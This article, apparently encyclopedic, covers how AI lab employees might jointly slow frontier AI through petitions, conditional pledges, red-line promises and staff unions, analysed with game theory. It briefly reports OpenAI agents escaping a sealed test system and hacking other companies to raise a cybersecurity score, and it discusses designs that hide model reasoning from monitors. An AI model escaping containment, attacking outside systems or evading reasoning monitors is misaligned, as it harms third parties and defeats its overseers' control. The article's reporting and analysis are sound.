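# Collective action by AI lab employees as a way to slow dangerous AI development

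## What is proposed, and who would have to act

Collective action by AI lab employees is a proposed way to slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers and engineers who think their employers are moving too fast would jointly withhold their work, or threaten to, until the companies slow down or accept stronger safeguards. Supporters include current and former staff, as well as outside writers and campaigners. By the autumn of 2026, staff had signed petitions, criticised the industry under their own names and resigned individually, but they had not jointly refused to work.

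The proposals concern employees of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They aim to slow capabilities work, the research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful, as opposed to work on making them safe. The two sometimes overlap. For example, a better method of getting a model to follow instructions probably makes it safer in some respects, but also more useful and easier to sell.

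Much of the worry among staff concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces more capable AI systems. This is already partly happening. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Writing code is only part of AI research, so this doesn't mean that Claude did 80% of the research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the registration statement Anthropic filed ahead of its stock market listing that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan.

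### Why stopping alone looks pointless

Many people who work at AI labs say the work frightens them. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared what is coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Geoff Penington wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wishes they were harder. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* includes both remarks in a collection of statements from people who signed a petition about AI development. Gao says the work continues because nobody is willing to stop unilaterally.

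Axios describes the situation between companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows alone risks losing its business and its technical lead. Executives describe their own position similarly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a company meeting in September 2026 that OpenAI could pace its development, perhaps together with other labs, and that some of them might not agree, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*. On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down by itself.

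An individual researcher faces a smaller version of the same problem. She gives up *c* by refusing to do capabilities work, values a slowdown at *B*, and raises the chance of one by *p* if she refuses alone. Refusing alone makes sense only if *p* × *B* is greater than *c*. In a company of several thousand people, *p* is close to zero, because a colleague can pick up the task and the other labs carry on anyway. If five hundred researchers refuse together, each still gives up about *c* (perhaps less, since a company would hesitate to dismiss five hundred researchers at once), but the chance of a slowdown may rise a good deal. This is a collective action problem, because all of them may keep working even though each would prefer that they all refuse.

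The difficulty of the problem depends on what an employee would do if she knew that her colleagues were going to refuse. She might gladly join them, in which case she needs only assurance that they will act, which an arrangement that lets people commit together could provide. Or she might prefer to let her colleagues make the sacrifice while she keeps her job and benefits from the slowdown. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and a promise from the others would not change her mind. Workforces presumably include both kinds of people.

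Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate should think *B*, the value of a slowdown, is very large, so even a tiny *p* might justify a large sacrifice. Such a person may hold back because she suspects that *p* is negative, as it would be if her replacement cared less about safety or a more reckless lab won. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, attributed roughly this view to his former colleagues. In an account that Fortune (2026) quoted, he described them as understanding the risks well but "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would act as responsibly. An employee who believes this has a reason to keep working even if everyone else at her lab would stop with her, which is why the more ambitious proposals try to enlist staff at several companies at once.

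For many employees *c* is very large. Part of their pay is unvested equity, company shares that an employee forfeits by leaving before a set date. According to Anthropic's filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, the company's outstanding stock options at the end of June 2026 were worth about $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them. Holders could already exercise about $50.1 billion of that. The remaining $48 billion, spread evenly over a workforce of about 5,300, would come to about $9 million each. The filing does not disclose how the options are distributed, and the distribution is surely very uneven, so this average shows only the order of magnitude. Wealth that has already vested makes leaving easier. In April, Anthropic let selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sell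 about $4.66 billion of shares, and a researcher who has banked several million dollars can afford to walk out.

Employees who speak out also risk their reputations and their jobs. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had long avoided speaking too publicly for fear of seeming alarmist. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety staff around the start of October. The three say the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, but OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

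### Forms of action, from cheap to costly

Of the proposed actions, signing a petition carries the least risk for an employee. More than 1,200 lab employees signed Pacing the Frontier, the appeal to the US government that Gao's and Penington's remarks come from. Anthropic's chief executive signed it too, so few of them are likely to have feared for their jobs. The low risk also limits what a petition can achieve. Pacing the Frontier asks the government to prepare the means of slowing AI development, but it doesn't ask the employers to do anything.

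Public dissent is riskier, because employees speak in their own words and under their own names. Two people did this in September 2026 while still employed at their labs. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

An employee who declines tasks stays in the job but refuses a particular kind of work. She might decline to help train a larger model, or to work on a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and offer to do safety research instead. If she does this alone, her manager can give the task to someone else and mark her down at the next review, or dismiss her. In a work stoppage, a group stops all work for a fixed period or until the employer meets a demand. Under some proposals, people would instead take holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid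 leave at the same time, which could cause a similar interruption with less open defiance.

A collective refusal is an agreement by several employees to decline tasks, stop work or resign. It is the form of action that people hope could slow the labs directly. Mass resignation requires the greatest sacrifice. Employees who leave lose their salary and unvested equity, and foreign staff on employer-sponsored visas may lose the right to remain in the country.

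How much employees give up is only a rough guide to how much pressure they put on the company. Strikers can return to work after a bargain and strike again, while people who resign have little leverage left beyond publicity. Some proposals therefore treat mass resignation mainly as a threat, in which staff promise to resign if the company crosses a red line, meaning an action described in advance. The threat works only if executives believe that staff would give up their shares, which is easier to believe when the red line marks something grave. But staff who wait for something grave may act too late.

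### Who would have to act

Nobody outside the companies has exact figures for the workforce. Mowshowitz reports that on 28 July 2026 Andrew Trask counted 10,473 people on LinkedIn at OpenAI, 10,219 at Google's AI operation including DeepMind, and 5,567 at Anthropic. The total is about 26,000, not including Meta and xAI. The LinkedIn figures are probably too high. Anthropic's own count two months later was only 5,300, though the company had presumably grown. Fortune (2026), citing a Financial Times report, put OpenAI at about 4,500 in March with a plan to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, which is hard to reconcile with more than 10,000 in July. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, warns that OpenAI and Anthropic report staff numbers only sporadically and that a published count may be months old.

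The labs' growth matters as much as their size. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its employees in September 2026 had joined since then. Most of these newer employees have had little time for their shares to vest, and few can have known the company when it was small enough for everyone to argue with the founders. OpenAI planned to hire mainly for product development, engineering, research and sales.

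Most of these people do not do frontier research, and what a refusal could achieve depends heavily on which jobs the participants hold. Safety researchers are the most likely to take part but probably the least able to slow capabilities work by stopping, since they would be stopping safety work. They are also few. Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Their leverage comes from the testing that labs have promised to do before releasing a model and from the reassurance that their presence gives the public. If they refused to test, a company would have to delay a release or visibly break its promise.

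Collective action would do little more than register a protest unless many capabilities researchers joined. They know how to design and run the training of a new model, much of what they know is unpublished, and a lab cannot replace many of them quickly. Published headcounts do not give the number of capabilities researchers or the share of them who would like to slow down.

Managers can exert influence without striking. A research director, for example, can move people and computing power from one project to another. But US labour law gives supervisors none of the protection that it gives ordinary employees who act together over their working conditions. A supervisor is someone with real authority to hire, discipline or direct others, so a team lead may or may not count as one. Senior people at the labs are also unusually sympathetic to the cause. The signers of Pacing the Frontier include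 chief scientists and company founders, so employees who press for a slowdown may find that their managers say they agree.

Everyone else, from sales staff and lawyers to product engineers, could damage a lab's revenue by stopping work but would slow its research only indirectly. The engineers who keep the computing clusters running are an exception, since a training run depends on them hour by hour. In any of these jobs, a worker on an H-1B visa, the usual US permit for skilled foreign staff, risks much more than a citizen by taking the same action, because the worker generally has sixty days after losing a job to find another sponsor.

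### The summer of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that work on their own for long periods, had broken out of a sealed test system and got online. Axios reported that they then hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. After the disclosure, employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the companies were building AI too fast, nine people told the New York Times in an account carried by The Irish Times.

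A second, louder round followed Coxon's resignation on 8 September. A dozen employees said that people at several labs, including Meta, met in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners to organise an effort to raise awareness of the risks. Six people told the reporters Isaac and Conger, for *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, that some employees had urged their top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. In Anthropic group chat messages seen by the newspaper, one employee wrote that Coxon had only said in public what they had all been saying. Two people recalled colleagues joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

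The reporting is good evidence that these conversations took place and that some of them reached the executives, but a dozen mostly anonymous employees cannot establish whether a hundred people took part or several thousand. It is also unclear how much staff pressure influenced the executives. Altman told employees that week that OpenAI was willing to decelerate alongside its rivals, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay a few days later calling for a slower pace. But in July Altman had already been talking to White House officials about the need to slow down. According to the same reporting, the companies' reasons for holding back included upcoming stock market listings, competition from Chinese developers and a fear that agreeing among themselves to pause would bring antitrust trouble.

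AI lab employees who fear what they are building disagree about whether to quit or stay. Some think they should quit, because their work adds to the danger whatever their intentions, and because a public departure can reach people whom an internal memo never will. Coxon's post, for example, drew more than 150 million views and the attention of lawmakers. Others think that employees who quit give up their leverage, because the company needs their work. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold their companies to safety commitments. She acknowledged that many were asking whether they should leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask how to use their "leverage in staying".

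## How a conditional pledge would work

An employee who would stop work alongside her colleagues, but not alone, needs a way to find out whether they will stop too. A conditional pledge could give her one. It is a promise to act that binds the signer only if enough others make the same promise. Economists call the general form an assurance contract, in which nobody has to act unless participation reaches a stated threshold. As of early October 2026, there is no sign that anyone has launched such a pledge at an AI lab, so most of what follows describes designs that do not appear to have been tried there.

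### The arithmetic of signing

Suppose each employee who stops work loses *c*, and everyone at the company gains a larger amount, *b*, if the number who stop reaches a threshold, *T*. Everyone gains because employees who keep working benefit from a slower race as much as those who stop. The table shows the outcome for one employee, depending on how many of her colleagues stop or sign.

| | Fewer than *T* − 1 colleagues | Exactly *T* − 1 | *T* or more |
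|---|---|---|---|
| She stops work without a pledge | −*c* | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |
| She signs the pledge | 0 | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |
| She does neither | 0 | 0 | *b* |

The pledge changes only one entry in the payoff table: an employee no longer loses *c* if too few colleagues join her. If enough colleagues sign without her, she is still better off by *c* if she doesn't sign. Her signature brings the pledge into effect only if exactly *T* − 1 colleagues have signed, which is unlikely at a company with thousands of staff.

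In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, the economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) illustrates this with a town that needs a dike six feet high to hold back a river, where anything lower is useless. In his example, a person who builds alone loses 100, one who builds with everyone else gains 900, and one who stays at home while the others build gains 950. If the mayor calls volunteers to the town hall and promises to start only if enough of them turn up, nobody risks losing 100, but people are still tempted to stay at home in the hope of gaining 950.

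The mayor can remove that temptation by refusing to build unless the whole town agrees, because anyone who refuses would then be flooded too. But one stubborn or confused person could block the plan, and anyone who expects a refusal has no reason to walk to the town hall. At a lab with thousands of employees, somebody will certainly decline, so a realistic threshold has to be well below the full workforce, which brings back the temptation to let others sign.

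An ordinary assurance contract is enough for people who only want to know that others will act too. Employees who fear that AI may kill everyone are perhaps more like these people than like the self-interested townspeople in the payoff example, but nobody has measured this.

### Paying signers when the pledge fails

Tabarrok's remedy for the selfish case is the dominance assurance contract (he writes "dominant"), which also pays those who accepted if the threshold is missed. An organiser offers a contract to *N* people. If fewer than *K* accept, the organiser pays *F* to each person who accepted. If *K* or more accept, each of them pays the organiser *S*, and the organiser produces something worth *V* to everyone.

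When *K* equals *N*, so that everyone has to accept, accepting is the better choice whatever a person believes about the others. If she expects somebody to refuse, she should accept because she will collect *F*. If she expects everybody else to accept, she should accept because refusing would lose her *V* − *S*. In Tabarrok's example in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), she would pay $80 for something worth $100 to her, a gain of $20. Pessimism about the others can cause an ordinary assurance contract to fail, but here it gives people a reason to sign because they expect to collect *F*.

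The result is weaker when *K* is smaller than *N*. In the stable outcomes, exactly *K* people accept and the rest refuse and benefit anyway, but the theory doesn't predict who will accept. The result is also weaker when the organiser doesn't know how much each person values the good. For a large group whose values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, Tabarrok finds that a profit-seeking organiser should set the threshold at about half the group. The contract then succeeds only about half the time, even though he assumes the good costs nothing to produce.

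Experiments give the idea some support. Tabarrok reports that the economists Cason and Zubrickas tested these contracts in 2017 and found that they increased the provision of public goods. He has since worked with them, and he writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the payments work in laboratory experiments. However, Tabarrok is not a neutral judge because he invented the mechanism, and the participants in these experiments were not risking their careers.

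The mechanism probably would not carry over to a work stoppage. In Tabarrok's model, the organiser earns *S* from each participant on success, which makes it worth risking *F* on failure. A walkout earns the organiser nothing, so a donor would have to fund the failure payments. The organiser in the model can also collect participants' money in advance, which is impossible with the months of conduct that signers of a pledge promise. An engineer with no worries about AI could sign just to get the payment, expecting the pledge to fail. If many people did that, the organiser could no longer tell from the number of signatures how many people were willing to stop, and the pledge might even reach its threshold because of signers who never meant to keep it.

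### The May 2026 proposal

The most detailed plan for the AI labs is *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted in May 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many people concerned with AI safety write. The author took the idea partly from biologists' voluntary moratorium on mirror-life research. He or she could not lead the project and offered it to anyone willing to take it up.

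Organisers would start by surveying lab employees, asking whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what holds them back. The answers would reveal sensitive beliefs and intentions, and could put people's jobs at risk if they leaked. The author therefore thinks the survey would need approval from an institutional review board (an ethics committee for research on people), which in practice means partnering with a university or research organisation.

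If the survey found enough interest, the organisers would open the pledge. Each signer would agree to leave capabilities work for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of each frontier lab signed. (This *K* is unrelated to Tabarrok's *K*.) The proposal leaves both numbers open. To leave capabilities work, a signer could take leave, walk out against company policy, or keep coming to the office and refuse to do anything except safety research.

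Signers would register on a secure website under their real names and prove where they work. The site would keep the names confidential and publish them only if the pledge reached its threshold. Meanwhile, it would display a running count for each lab under a disguised name, such as "Org. A: 27". The count would show the public how many researchers were willing to make a real sacrifice for a slowdown, and signers could see when the threshold was close and prepare for it. Signers whose circumstances changed could revoke their pledge, and those who left their lab would be expected to.

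The author's provisional list of labs comprises OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring *N* signers at every one of them is very demanding, because the pledge fails if a single lab falls short, however many people sign elsewhere. Pacing the Frontier, the July petition to the US government, gives a rough idea of the numbers. In Andrew Trask's count, which Mowshowitz reproduces, the signers included 546 people at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google (1.9%). Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. If *N* were 150, then even on the very generous assumption that everyone who signed the petition would also promise to stop work, those three labs would qualify but xAI would not, so nobody would stop.

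Dropping xAI and the Chinese labs from the list would make the threshold easier to reach but would leave more companies free to continue AI development. The author asks readers whether Western researchers would still take part without the Chinese labs.

*N* is hard to choose even within one company. Tabarrok's analysis suggests setting the threshold slightly above the number of people likely to accept, because that gives each person the best chance of being the deciding signatory. At most labs that number might be a few dozen, which is probably too few to slow anything. The pledge also counts signatories regardless of their jobs, so a hundred and fifty safety researchers would satisfy the condition while capabilities work went on much as before. An organiser could count only the people who design and train models, but a smaller eligible group makes it easier for a manager to guess who has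 signed.

A more flexible design would let each signer choose her own threshold, so that one person agrees to stop work if 50 others do and a more cautious colleague only if 500 do. The organiser would then look for the largest group in which everybody's condition holds. Manifund's *An online platform to solve collective action and coordination problems* mentions this option in its description of Spartacus.app, a website for conditional commitments. Individual thresholds would spare the organiser from guessing one correct number, but a small group willing to accept low thresholds could end up stopping work alone.

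### An example with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented, except a $500 payment that comes from a real suggestion. A researcher has $4 million of unvested equity, less than half the crude average for Anthropic given earlier. She thinks there is a 2% chance that her name will leak while the pledge is open, and a 25% chance that, if it does, her employer will find a reason to dismiss her. Her expected loss from the risk of a leak is 0.02 × 0.25 × $4 million, or $20,000.

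Some years ago a commenter on an online forum suggested a dominance assurance contract for AI engineers. If at least 90% of the engineers at each of several named labs signed, the signers would all quit. Otherwise each signer would receive $500. That is one fortieth of this researcher's expected loss from a leak. Even if she were certain to receive the $500, it would cover her expected loss only if the chance of both a leak and a dismissal were below 1 in 8,000. But she would be paid only if the pledge failed. If she puts the chance of that at 80%, she needs a payment of $25,000 to break even. An organiser who expected 1,000 signers would have to set aside $25 million.

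If she is also tempted to leave signing to others, the risk of a leak is the smaller part of the problem. Suppose stopping work would cost her $400,000 in lost pay, delayed vesting and the risk of dismissal, and a slowdown is worth $2 million to her. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the pledge will fall short whether or not she signs, a 19.9% chance that it will succeed without her, and a 0.1% chance that her signature will decide it. If her signature decides it, she gains $1.6 million after subtracting the cost of stopping work, so a 0.1% chance of that is worth $1,600. But signing also carries a 19.9% chance of giving up $400,000 for a slowdown that would have happened anyway, an expected cost of $79,600. Signing therefore leaves her $78,000 worse off on average before counting the risk of a leak, and $98,000 worse off after. The failure payment would have to be $122,500 to change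 her mind.

Someone who sees the $400,000 as her fair share and wouldn't want to avoid it can leave the $79,600 out of the calculation. She then has only the $20,000 to worry about, which organisers can reduce by keeping names secret.

### Keeping the names secret

Many employees hid their names even on Pacing the Frontier, a request to the government that OpenAI's chief scientist signed. On 28 July the public list had 1,134 signers, and 267 of them, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, according to a copy made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*). A promise to stop work would presumably make people more nervous than a request to the government.

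The organisers have to verify that signers work where they claim to. They could send a confirmation link to a work email address, but the employer runs the mail server and can search it. The May proposal offers no real solution and expresses doubt that a work address can be authenticated with zero risk. Spartacus.app lists identity checks and unique invitation codes among its tools. A passport would confirm a signer's identity but not her employer. A payslip would confirm both, but the organisers would then hold a sensitive document. Colleagues could vouch for each other by passing on invitation codes, though each recruiter would know whom she invited.

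Companies can also use indirect evidence to identify employees. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, they look at how often each employee opened a document that later leaked, and they connect internal complaints with later disclosures. A public count of signatures would give them more evidence. If a lab's count rises by one the day after a small team has an angry meeting, a manager may be able to guess who signed. Updating the count once a month, or in steps of 25, would make this harder. Failure payments would increase the risk of identification, because the money has to go to real people's bank accounts.

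Cryptography can deal with part of this. *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that a non-profit of the same name built for people who have experienced sexual assault or professional sexual coercion. A user enters what happened and who did it, and her device encrypts the entry. If the system finds that different users have named the same perpetrator, a counsellor can read their entries, and according to Rajan, Callisto's chief technology officer, nobody else can.

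One method Callisto uses is Shamir secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that any *T* of them can rebuild it but fewer reveal nothing about it. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and *T* points determine a curve of degree *T* − 1. The designer draws a random curve of that degree that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value, and gives each participant one other point on it. Anyone with *T* points can recover the curve and read off the key, but *T* − 1 points are consistent with every possible key. In a pledge, each signature could carry one point, and the list of names would open only when *T* people had signed, so even a careless or frightened administrator couldn't open it early.

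The pieces can also go to independent custodians, such as a law firm, a university and a foreign charity. *Finding Safety in Numbers* (2018) proposes an escrow, a neutral store for secret allegations, that divides each one among several parties so that coercing one party achieves nothing. The design is meant to stop powerful people from discovering allegations against them early, suppressing or altering them, and retaliating. In another paper called *Callisto*, Arrieta and Eger (2026) argue that "conditional, concealed coordination" of this kind lets organisations form where open organising would be too risky. Their argument could plausibly apply to dissent at an AI lab, though their evidence comes from sexual assault survivors.

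A pledge is harder to protect than a set of matching allegations, because the names are revealed once enough people sign, and some of the signers may be fake. If the threshold were 300 and 250 real employees had signed, a company could register 50 invented ones and read all 250 real names. It could also set up a false pledge to see who signs. Manifund's page on Spartacus.app acknowledges the risk of both fake accounts and "honeypot" campaigns. Keeping the names secret therefore depends on verifying that signers are employees, and nobody has found a safe way to do that. Withdrawing a signature is also awkward, because a signer who has handed over her piece of the key has to trust the custodians to destroy it.

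### Red lines instead of numbers

Staff can also tie their promise to something the company does. In the red-line version, employees all sign the same public text, promising to resign if the company takes a named step, such as abandoning a particular safety commitment. A third party holds the signatures, tells the employer how many there are but not whose they are, and judges whether the company has crossed the line. This promise succeeds best if nobody has to resign, whereas the May pledge would slow research directly only if people stopped doing it.

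Resignation costs far more than a temporary stoppage. The researcher in the example would lose her $4 million for certain, ten times what she expected to lose by stopping work for a while. And unless the contract also sets a minimum number of signatories, she might resign with only eleven other people. A hybrid seems better, in which the promise binds only if the company crosses the line and at least *T* people have signed.

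The hard part of a conditional pledge is wording the condition that triggers it. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) offers a useful template, although it concerns promises made by companies. In its example, the trigger is a dangerous capability, roughly the ability to advise someone successfully on producing and releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model has that capability may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This is much more precise than a promise to be careful, but people could still argue for months about what "reliably" and "highly unlikely" mean.

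If the red line is vague, such as "racing recklessly", each signer can decide afterwards that it hasn't been crossed. A precise line is harder to dispute, but the employer can get around it. If staff promise to resign over any training run above a certain size, the company can split the run in two, or find a method that gets the same improvement from a smaller one. A clause against evasion would help, but it would bring back some of the vagueness and leave more for the judge to decide.

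Another weakness of borrowing a line from the company's own safety policy is that the company can rewrite the policy. According to a September 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times, *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them under competitive pressure. Signers could guard against this by attaching a dated copy of the policy to their contract.

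The judge also needs to know what is happening inside the lab, and the people who could tell her are probably bound by confidentiality agreements. The parties could choose an event that outsiders can see, such as the release of a model without a promised safety report, but by then the company may have been using the model internally for months. Waiting also weakens the threat, because a company loses little when researchers it no longer needs resign, and Astral Codex Ten warns that AI could start making lab researchers obsolete as soon as next year.

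### Broken promises and stalled counts

Once a pledge reaches its threshold and the names are published, the employer can talk to each signer privately, offer one a promotion, move another to a safety team, and remind a third that her visa depends on her job. Some will back out. Jordan Braunstein, the founder of Spartacus.app, concedes on Manifund's page that the site cannot force people to follow through and that he expects some not to. He hopes that publishing the names will add social pressure, and he has considered asking participants to put money at stake.

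Organisers can allow for this by raising the threshold. If they need 300 people to stop and expect 60% of signers to keep their word (again, invented figures), they need 500 signatures. But 500 signatures are harder to collect, and a signer who doubts her colleagues will also doubt the organisers' 60%. Deposits that signers forfeit if they keep working would deter casual promises, but then somebody has to check who has stopped. The May proposal's broad definition of leaving makes that difficult. A researcher who stays in the office and says she is doing only safety work may actually be improving the next model, and some work will be hard to classify even if she is honest about it.

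A pledge could also stall publicly, with the website showing "Org. A: 27" month after month. The May proposal argues that even this would have some value, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and so undermine the claim that the industry can regulate itself. That is a fair point, but people would also read the count as evidence of how worried researchers are. If a full pledge would show that staff are seriously alarmed, a stalled one must be at least slight evidence that they aren't.

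How much a low count should matter depends on why people didn't sign. They may be content, afraid of their employer, unconvinced that the website is secure, or unaware of the pledge. The count would be the same in every case, so executives could choose the explanation that suited them. A few dozen promises would also look weak beside a petition with more than a thousand names. Surveying staff before opening the pledge is therefore sensible, because organisers who find little interest can drop the plan before a low count becomes public.

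### The nearest thing to a trial

Spartacus.app has come closest to testing the mechanism. The site, whose first working version launched in June 2024, hides names until a campaign reaches its threshold. In its demonstration, an engineer at a large AI company quietly gathers support among colleagues for halting a risky release. He asks them to join a group chat, which is a far smaller commitment than months away from work.

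In a 2026 update, Braunstein wrote that his team's small trials rarely met a success threshold or had a measurable impact. He attributed some of this to software flaws and to losing two engineers in a row, one of whom disappeared without warning. He also found that the most valuable uses depended on brief windows of opportunity that outsiders couldn't predict. The trials are weak evidence about frontier researchers, whom he had not recruited, but they do suggest that building the software is easier than the rest of the work.

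Braunstein has since turned the project towards AI safety. Nine organisations, including a New York effective altruism group interested in AI safety pledges, sent non-binding letters promising to try the platform if he found funding. None represents staff at a frontier lab. Employees organising at those labs seem to have chosen a different approach. The September reporting published in The Irish Times does not mention a conditional pledge, and the organisers in touch with Astral Codex Ten's author are increasingly interested in lasting staff organisations that could threaten to strike.

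## Staff organisations and agreements between them

A conditional pledge covers a single event, so once it has taken effect or failed, the signers have little left to bargain with until somebody organises another. A lasting organisation of employees could make several demands over the years, settle for part of what it asked for, and call off a stoppage when the company conceded. It could also negotiate with staff at a rival lab, which people who signed a pledge in secret cannot do as a group.

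The idea predates the unrest of 2026. *Unions for AI safety?*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that a union with roots in the AI safety community could lobby companies and governments more independently of the profit motive and protect employees who report safety problems. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives the fullest version.

### From a group to a strike threat

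Alexander suggests starting by putting up a sign that reads "OpenAI Safety Union" and finding at least two people to stand behind it, since US labour law already recognises two employees acting together over their working conditions. If "union" sounds too adversarial, they could call it a research council. He doesn't expect these groups to become officially recognised unions, which would require either a majority vote in a secret ballot or the employer's consent. A union that won such a vote could make the company bargain in good faith (though not agree to anything), but it would have less freedom to campaign on matters unrelated to work.

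The group then chooses demands that concern the workplace as well as safety, because the law protects strikers only within limits. Alexander lists whistleblower protection, outside audits and safety team staffing. He thinks recursive self-improvement would make a popular first issue, since AI that does AI research would also take over the researchers' jobs, so colleagues who have no particular fear of AI might join. He would also have staff ask how the company allocates its computing power and request the information needed to measure how fast AI is speeding up its own development.

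A lab could meet most of these demands without slowing its research. They are still useful to people who want a slowdown, because staff would struggle to negotiate a limit on how much of the research AI does without knowing how much it does already.

If the company refuses, the group threatens to stop work. Alexander expects the threat to succeed because good AI researchers are scarce. If a dozen of the best say they will walk out, he argues, the company will want to negotiate whether or not the law requires it to. He adds that staff could strike even over a demand unrelated to the workplace. They would lose their legal protection against dismissal, but firing them would make national news, and the company would lose people it can hardly replace.

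This depends on who the dozen are, because safety researchers have much less of that leverage. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, which shows, whatever the reason, that a lab will accept some bad publicity to dismiss a few specialists.

Some people think a formal union is also possible. Matt Bruenig, an American labour lawyer, argued this on X in reply to a pessimistic online post about organising lab staff, and persuaded its author that a union was more feasible than the post had suggested. The author had worried that unions can't bargain over business strategy, that team leaders might not be allowed to join, and that employees with visas or unvested equity had too much to lose. A commenter on the post addressed some of these concerns by listing terms that union contracts can include, such as dismissal only for just cause, help with immigration, severance pay, and shares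 that keep vesting during a strike.

The vesting term could matter a great deal at an AI lab. Suppose the $4 million of unvested equity held by the researcher in the earlier example vests evenly over four years. If vesting stops while she is on strike, a three-month strike sets her back by $250,000 in shares, on top of her lost salary. With the vesting clause, she loses only the salary. However, the union would first have to win the clause, so the first members to strike might have to do so without it.

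### One model design at two labs

Alexander's example of an agreement between labs concerns a design called a looped transformer. Leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes text through many layers of calculation. They usually write out some of their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it to catch mistakes or signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. A looped transformer sends its intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything, so it can do more of its reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read.

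Researchers were already worried about losing this readable text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in September that the reasoning of the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. There was also an effort to get the labs to adopt a common monitorability standard, and a comment collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* describes the three dismissed researchers as central to it.

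In the example, OpenAI's management tells its researchers to switch to a looped transformer, and the staff group refuses. Altman replies that if they don't build it, Anthropic will build it first. The OpenAI group then asks its counterpart at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If they say yes, both groups can tell their managers that holding back won't give the other company an advantage.

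The table uses invented numbers to illustrate why both groups are needed. Each cell gives OpenAI's gain or loss first and Anthropic's second. If only one company builds the looped model, it gains 5 and its rival loses ground. If both build it, each loses 2, because neither gets ahead and both have a model that is harder to control.

| | Anthropic keeps the readable design | Anthropic builds the looped design |
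|---|---|---|
| OpenAI keeps the readable design | 0, 0 | −5, +5 |
| OpenAI builds the looped design | +5, −5 | −2, −2 |

Without the staff groups, each company does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up at −2. Suppose a strike would take 8 from a company's payoff. If only OpenAI's staff threaten one, OpenAI holds back, Anthropic builds, and OpenAI loses 5. If both groups threaten one, a company that builds alone would gain 5 but lose 8, so neither builds and both end up at 0. The executives are better off than without the threats, which is why Alexander thinks a staff group could be useful even to a company whose leaders already want to be careful.

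### What the two groups would need to know

The threat deters a company only if staff are likely to notice what it is doing. With these numbers, the company still gains by building in secret if the chance of discovery is below five in eight, because the expected loss from a strike is then less than 5. A lab can give an experimental design to a small team and tell nobody else, and managers could choose team members who don't belong to the staff group.

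Each group also needs some assurance that the other lab is complying. Anthropic's staff can't describe an unreleased model to OpenAI's staff without breaking their duty of confidentiality, and Anthropic could dismiss them for it. They could perhaps agree to say only whether they knew of a breach of the agreement, but even a "no" would reveal something about Anthropic's research to a competitor. An outside evaluator with access to both labs could inspect the designs and report only whether each company was complying. The demand for independent evaluators could therefore make a deal between labs easier to reach, if the evaluators could see research in progress as well as finished models.

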